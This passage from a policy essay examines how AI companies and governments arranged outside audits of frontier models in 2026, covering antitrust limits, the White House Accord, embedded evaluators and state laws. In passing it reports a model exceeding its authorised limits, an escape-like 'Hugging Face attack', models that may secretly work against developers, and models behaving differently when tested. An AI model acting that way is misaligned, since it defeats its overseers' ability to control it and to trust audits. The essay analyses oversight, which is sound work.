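The second step may conflict with American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay products or slow their improvement could look like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

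Limits on speed matter most to Amodei's plan, but they carry the greatest legal risk. Companies have more freedom to share safety research or write technical standards, as many industries do. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or a law could remove the need for an agreement by imposing the same limit on every company. Each company can also decide independently, which is how embedded evaluators began, but that returns the companies to conditional promises. The antitrust problem is at least partly inertia, since it can delay companies that want to cooperate. It also gives a company that doesn't want to slow down a respectable reason not to.

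### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Under its four layers of control, each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

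The signatories use weak verbs, writing that they "believe" each company "should" implement these controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares this wording with the agreements that American officials negotiate when a foreign investment raises security concerns. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article, whose author led a team that negotiated them, argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. According to the article, the companies use "will" only to promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

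The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as writing that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The public can hold the companies to that promise, but it sets no deadline for hiring an auditor. A company that had hired none by December could reply that it was still committed to finding one.

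More seriously, the companies left important terms of the audits open. They didn't commit to a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The four layers also don't specify what an auditor may see, whether it may publish, or what a company must do after a bad report beyond fixing the problem. A company could satisfy the wording by paying a firm it likes to examine a few controls and report privately to the board. A commitment that outsiders could check might read, "By 1 January, each company will give its auditor access to every model in training, and the auditor will publish its findings within 60 days."

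The Accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop their models, since all four layers concern how well a company controls them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Because the Accord doesn't have the force of law, it can't exempt the companies from antitrust rules either.

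### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

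Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

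METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and can publish without approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they receive less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. An evaluator that needs permission to publish reassures outsiders much less, since they can't tell whether a missing report is late, unremarkable or alarming.

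OpenAI followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is making two assessments, of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and of monitoring. They focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
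- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

The access is narrower than Altman suggested. OpenAI gives each assessor what it needs for a particular evaluation, including unreleased models, source code and training data where relevant. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". In return for accepting those limits, Apollo obtained the right to disclose them publicly.

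Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the Accord and doesn't mention the September pledge. He seems to be right that the scheme differs from what Altman pledged. An employee can follow a suspicion from one project to another, but an assessor admitted to answer a set question may need permission to do so. The Accord's wording is vaguer, which makes it easier for OpenAI to fulfil. The scheme is a pilot, though, and OpenAI says that longer-term arrangements will follow.

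The most difficult issue was what reviewers could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open. Information needed to judge a risk is often also valuable to a competitor, and the same problem kept inspectors away from nuclear warheads. In February, Anthropic's policy already barred outside reviewers from disclosing a model's size or cost, so a reviewer might know how large a training run was but be unable to tell a government.

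### Evidence against the pessimists

Altman matched Amodei's pledge within hours, and two companies had outside evaluators working inside them in just over two months. By contrast, after discovering what Iraq had hidden, the IAEA took about six years to agree on wider access, and then had to persuade each state to accept it. The companies could bring in evaluators without a legislative vote or a rival's agreement. Both also had strong reasons to act after the summer's incidents, so they may move more slowly once public attention fades.

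OpenAI also restrained itself when it stood to lose by doing so. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed, in internal tests, to stay reliably within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Evidently the payoffs in the two-company example aren't fixed. With the example's payoffs, OpenAI should have been tempted to release the model, since its rivals hadn't promised to wait. But after the Hugging Face attack, another escape might have harmed the company far more than a late product.

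But OpenAI made this decision itself, based on its own tests, and outsiders couldn't check the decision or the tests. A company that withholds a model from the public can also keep using it internally. The episode is good evidence that companies sometimes hold back when they have seen a danger for themselves, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the danger were uncertain and the commercial loss larger.

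Outside access would have been most useful earlier in the process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development. Until recently, evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. They learned little about how the company used it internally, whether the company's monitors covered every copy, or how staff responded to warnings. The new arrangements improve on this.

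### Who chooses the auditor

METR and Apollo are at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, and a company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but he leaves out that those supervisors work for the government, that the bank can't replace them, and that their agency can order the bank to change.

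Anthropic has tried to limit this problem. Under its February policy, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with its staff. A reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but the companies still choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

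There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than a model's alignment, so an auditor of AI models who wanted to please a client would have even more room to do so.

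Random assignment would be hard to copy immediately because few organisations can do this work, and METR is already evaluating both companies. A shared fund would be easier. If the six signatories paid into one, no auditor would depend on a single client for income, though all would still depend on the industry.

### What the states require

In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Amodei called for the federal government to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Congress hasn't passed such a law, so states have acted first.

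Illinois's SB 315 would make outside audits mandatory rather than voluntary, but only from 2028. The earliest possible start, 1 January, is about 13 months after December 2026. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, models would by then complete tasks 3.6 to 9.5 times as long. Some delay is reasonable because there are few qualified auditors and no settled standards, and the EU had to postpone duties that depended on unfinished standards. But the companies' own evaluators were working within weeks, so the delay is harder to defend for basic rights such as access to internal records.

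New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company that earns billions. The law doesn't require companies to hire an outside auditor, so the state will mostly learn what they choose to examine and report.

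California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Two bills from 2025, described here as introduced, deal with the people who would check them. SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified companies would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The defence would give companies a reason to take part, but they could look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would want their business. A company that failed certification would lose the defence but would not have to withdraw its model. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. It addresses bad auditors more directly than SB 813, but neither bill required any company to have an audit.

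| | Who chooses the auditor | When it starts | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | October 2026 | METR can publish; Anthropic decides what to do |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | November 2026 | Assessors report; OpenAI decides what to do |
| White House Accord | Each company | No date | A board committee should ensure a repair |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit duty | January 2027 | The state can penalise false or missing reports |
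| California's SB 813, as introduced | The company, from licensed bodies | If the company applies | Loss of a legal defence |

Nobody in the table can order a company to stop training because an audit went badly, but governments may still go to court afterwards. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that claim yet. If an evaluator's published findings can serve as evidence in such cases, companies will have a stronger reason to act on them, but also to restrict what evaluators publish.

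Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and no statute removes this limit on audits, even when the auditor is honest and has full access. A certificate therefore shows how a model behaved while Apollo Research or another evaluator was testing it, and is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and pace the most advanced development. Because it would apply to every company at once, the law would remove both the antitrust problem and the excuse that a rival has not agreed. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposes letting a federal law broadly override state rules, a position that would keep Illinois's audits in place. As of 4 December, the proposal was only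 an outline.

Anthropic published its promise to pause in September 2023 and replaced it in February 2026 with promises that depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's clause about rivals dates from April 2025. Both companies could still use these exceptions in December 2026. On 12 September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised embedded evaluators. The first had begun work at Anthropic by 15 October, and OpenAI announced a narrower pilot on 16 November. The Accord of 29 September has no deadline, common auditor or penalty, and the companies have not agreed on a limit to the speed of development. New York's reporting duties start in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028.
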